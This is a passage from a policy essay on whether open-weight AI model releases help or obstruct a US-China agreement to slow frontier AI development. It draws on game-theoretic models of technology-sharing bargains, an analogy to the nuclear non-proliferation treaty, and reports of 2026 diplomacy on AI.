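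Chip controls and action against distillation might lengthen the American laboratories' lead and eventually give them more time for safety testing, but neither would require them to use the time that way. Limits on Chinese models in the United States could restore some of their profit from racing without delaying Moonshot.

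## Whether open releases help or block an agreement to slow down

An agreement between rivals could oblige them to slow down, which chip controls and limits on Chinese models do not. Each side would need a reason to sign the agreement and to keep it. Open releases affect those reasons because they change how far apart the rivals are and what they still have to offer each other.

### Trading discoveries for restraint

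Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager ask whether a similar bargain could prevent an AI race. The leader would share some of its discoveries, and the laggard would stop working towards the most powerful AI.

In their model, two states build up knowledge one discovery at a time. In the main worked example, doing research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period and gives it a 40% chance of making a discovery. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or half that to each state if both have it. A discovery that is new to both states has a 10% chance of being a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Research also causes accidents,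 which lower each state's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period for every state doing research.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, they race until one wins.

Under the deal, the leader still reaches the breakthrough after 25 periods on average. The deal halves the number of accidents and removes the rival that might have made the leader hurry. The leader would still have to choose to use that freedom for safety, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model.

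### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

The table shows each side's expected payoffs from racing and from the deal. They use the example's numbers and exclude what each state earns from knowledge it already has. The leader's payoffs apply just after it makes a discovery, when it must decide whether to share it.

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard: race or deal | Leader: race or deal | Result |
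|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1.7 or −2.4 | 24.9 or 28.2 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | −4.7 or −2.4 | 27.3 or 28.2 | The deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | −8.2 or −2.4 | 28.7 or 28.2 | The leader stops sharing |

The leader and the laggard both prefer the deal only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. At a gap of three, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

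Whether open releases help or block an agreement to slow down depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a competitor that is far enough behind gives up without a deal, so a large gap prevents a race. If they are worth too much, the competitors can't reach a deal, however large the gap between them.

Lower stakes can also prevent a deal, because a leader with little to fear from losing won't give up discoveries to prevent a race. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard accepted the deal and the leader refused it at every gap.

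They see the same pattern in the negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban that offered other countries little in return. Several of those countries, close enough to building a bomb to worry the superpowers, demanded access to civilian nuclear technology. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967, and the final version promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses.

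The case is disputed. Stafford and Trager cite the historian Dane Swango, who denies that the treaty was a bargain of this kind. They also cite studies that found countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Civilian help can make weapons easier to develop, and there is a similar danger with general-purpose AI.

### Why sharing can work where payment fails

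If the leader offered the laggard ongoing payments not to do research, the deal would collapse before it began. The leader would keep making discoveries while the laggard stood still, so eventually the laggard would be too far behind to race and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that expected this would start racing before the payments stopped, and a leader that expected that would stop paying even earlier. A single large payment would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

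Sharing avoids the problem because the laggard never falls further behind, so it can always go back to racing. That gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. Payment works in some versions of the model, including some where sharing fails. Sharing works better when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off.

Stafford and Trager mention API access as another way to compensate a laggard, which could then use the technology without learning how it works. As with payment, the leader could cut off access once the laggard had fallen far behind. Downloaded weights are harder to take away, and the laggard can learn something from studying them, though less than from the leader's training methods.

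A deal to slow down doesn't require either side to see everything the other does. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but openly using what it finds, or having an accident, would expose it. The deal can still hold if the breakthrough is distant or accidents would do serious damage. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. This deal can also hold, but it may collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share on time.

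### What open releases do to the bargain

Stafford and Trager do not discuss open-weight models, so applying their result to such models is an inference. In the worked example, the discoveries that the laggard receives are worth about 35 to it in total. Without those discoveries, giving up research would leave the laggard with a payoff of about −37, much worse than racing at any gap, so it would have no reason to sign.

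If the leader's companies publish their discoveries, the laggard gets them whether or not it stops its own research, so the leader can no longer offer them as a reward or withhold them as a punishment. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, could withhold their help. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers began to help only countries that had joined non-proliferation agreements, which persuaded some countries to join.

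When the laggard publishes its models, the leader keeps its secrets. But if the releases help the laggard catch up, for example because outsiders improve its models, the gap between the two may move into or out of the range where an agreement to slow down is possible.

| Gap before the release | Without the release | If the leader publishes | If the laggard's releases bring it closer |
|---|---|---|---|
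| **Large** | The leader sees no need for a deal | The gap may shrink to the middle range, but the leader has less left to trade | A deal may become possible, because the leader now has a rival worth bargaining with |
| **Middle** | A deal can hold | The laggard gets the benefits without the restraint | The deal may fail, because the laggard now has a good chance of winning |
| **Small** | The laggard prefers to race | The laggard has even less reason to stop | The laggard still prefers to race |

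The United States still has something to trade, because its companies keep their best models and most of their training methods private. But Chinese open releases make that trade less attractive to other countries, because a government that can download a Kimi model needs American help less.

It's unclear which row describes the United States and China. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months, but the gap in the model is a number of discoveries, and nobody knows how many discoveries happen in a month.

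### If everyone expects to share the benefits

Bostrom gives a reason why openness could make an agreement easier. If developers and their backers expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even if someone else builds it first, they have less reason to put speed before safety and can cooperate more easily. Early openness might create that expectation by establishing a norm or through commitments that developers can't easily abandon.

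In Stafford and Trager's model, the prospect of sharing would reduce the harm from losing. When that harm is set at 4, a laggard one discovery behind refuses the deal. At 2, with all else equal, the laggard narrowly accepts, and so does the leader. The prospect of sharing can therefore bring closely matched rivals to an agreement, but if the harm falls to 1, the leader no longer wants one.

That last result is a weaker objection to Bostrom than it seems. He argues in part that rivals who are less afraid of losing will take more care even without a formal deal. The model can't test this because states in it can't choose how much to spend on safety.

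A harder problem is that free models do not give everyone an equal share of AI's benefits. Bostrom recognised that computing power might remain private even if other parts of advanced AI were free. A country that can't afford the chips to run Kimi K3 has to rent access from someone who can. If the most powerful AI runs mostly in a few countries' data centres, other countries may expect little benefit from it, even if the weights are free.

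Current open releases also do not guarantee future ones, so a government deciding whether it can accept losing the race has little reason to assume that the winner will share its models.

If AI models are free and chips are scarce, chips may be better to trade than discoveries. Stafford and Trager's model suggests that a laggard that received chips for its own data centres could still go back to racing if the leader broke its promise. The leader could more easily cut off rented computing power, which would make its promise less credible. But chips also help a laggard cheat, and the United States has been trying to keep its best chips away from China.

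### Copies, newcomers and the limits of a pact

An agreement can cover unreleased models, but it cannot take back published ones. For this reason, Commey's model includes a one-time cost for open release. Everyone with enough hardware will keep at least the capability of the strongest published model, even if the signatories later decide that this level is dangerous.

Newcomers can also build on published weights. If the United States and China persuaded their leading developers to pause for a year, a company in a third country could spend that year improving the last Kimi model. The two countries might then feel they had given up their lead for nothing and end the pause.

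A pact also becomes harder to keep as the number of developers grows. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 81% with four developers but only 36% with twenty. Bostrom adds that publishing code and research may spread development so widely that governments find it harder to take control of it. That would hinder an agreement, because a government can't promise restraint on behalf of companies it doesn't control.

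The main reply is that downloading a model isn't enough to build a better one. Training the next frontier model still takes a large data centre, and few organisations have one. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that others would probably notice. A pact could therefore cover the owners of large computing clusters without restricting most people who download weights.

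Commey distinguishes between having the weights and being able to use them. In one version of his model, a group gains the capability when it finds a substitute or is ready to run the published model, whichever comes first. If a country needs 12 months to get the chips for Kimi K3 and would otherwise have needed 18 months to find a comparable model, publication saves it six months instead of 18. Limits on chips could lengthen the wait for hardware even though the weights are public.

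The reply is weaker if the computing power needed for a strong model keeps falling. By Epoch AI's estimates, a pact signed in August 2025 that covered only training runs above 10²⁵ operations would have applied to GPT-5 but not to Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well five months later. The signatories would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring in more companies and countries. Fine-tuning a published model can take much less computing power than training one, so a limit designed for full training runs might not cover it.

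### Testing the same model together

Open weights could make the testing part of an agreement easier. American and Chinese testers can download the same file, run the same tests on their own machines and compare results. If they disagree, each can check the other's work.

Outside researchers may also be better at judging safety. Bostrom suggests that developers can more easily fool themselves about how safe their AI is than about how capable it is, because they get clearer feedback on capability. Outsiders might correct that bias. They may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about improving another company's product. But the same access lets them improve the model's capabilities, so the benefit depends on what they work on.

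Joint tests could give the two governments a common way to measure danger before they negotiate limits. But they wouldn't show whether either side was keeping to a pause. Inspectors would need evidence about data centres and chips to check that.

An agreement might not need published weights. Bostrom points out that openness about capabilities and plans helps others prepare without giving them the technical details. Governments could tell each other about large training runs, or let foreign experts test a closed model under supervision. Rivals would learn less about how to build the model than from a public release, but they would have to trust that the developer had shown them its strongest version.

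### What governments had agreed by December 2026

China presents openness and international governance as parts of the same policy. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, encourages cross-border open-source communities and calls for better ways to test AI for risks. It does not propose a pause in frontier development.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil and Ethiopia, among others, and describes the organisation as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the United Nations system.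 UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing. The next day, President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years.

The organisation resembles the technology-sharing half of the nuclear bargain. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but Xinhua mentions no research that members must give up. Of the founders named here, only China has a developer near the frontier. The organisation could spread Chinese models and safety methods, but a pact to slow frontier development would also need the United States.

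The United States and China began a separate dialogue on AI during Xi's visit to Washington in September. They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the dialogue, which are almost identical. Neither mentions open-weight models.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The US-China dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

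An incident channel could be especially useful for open-weight models. If Moonshot found a dangerous fault in a model it had published, Americans running their own copies would need a warning. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

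Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither commitment limits how fast companies train new models.

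EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. China gives up less by taking Xi's position than the United States would, because a slowdown at the frontier would give Chinese developers time to catch up.

Just before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs as a threat to the improvement in relations. The curbs also make it less likely that the two countries will agree to exchange chips for restraint on AI, when China can already download some American models and openly releases many of its own.
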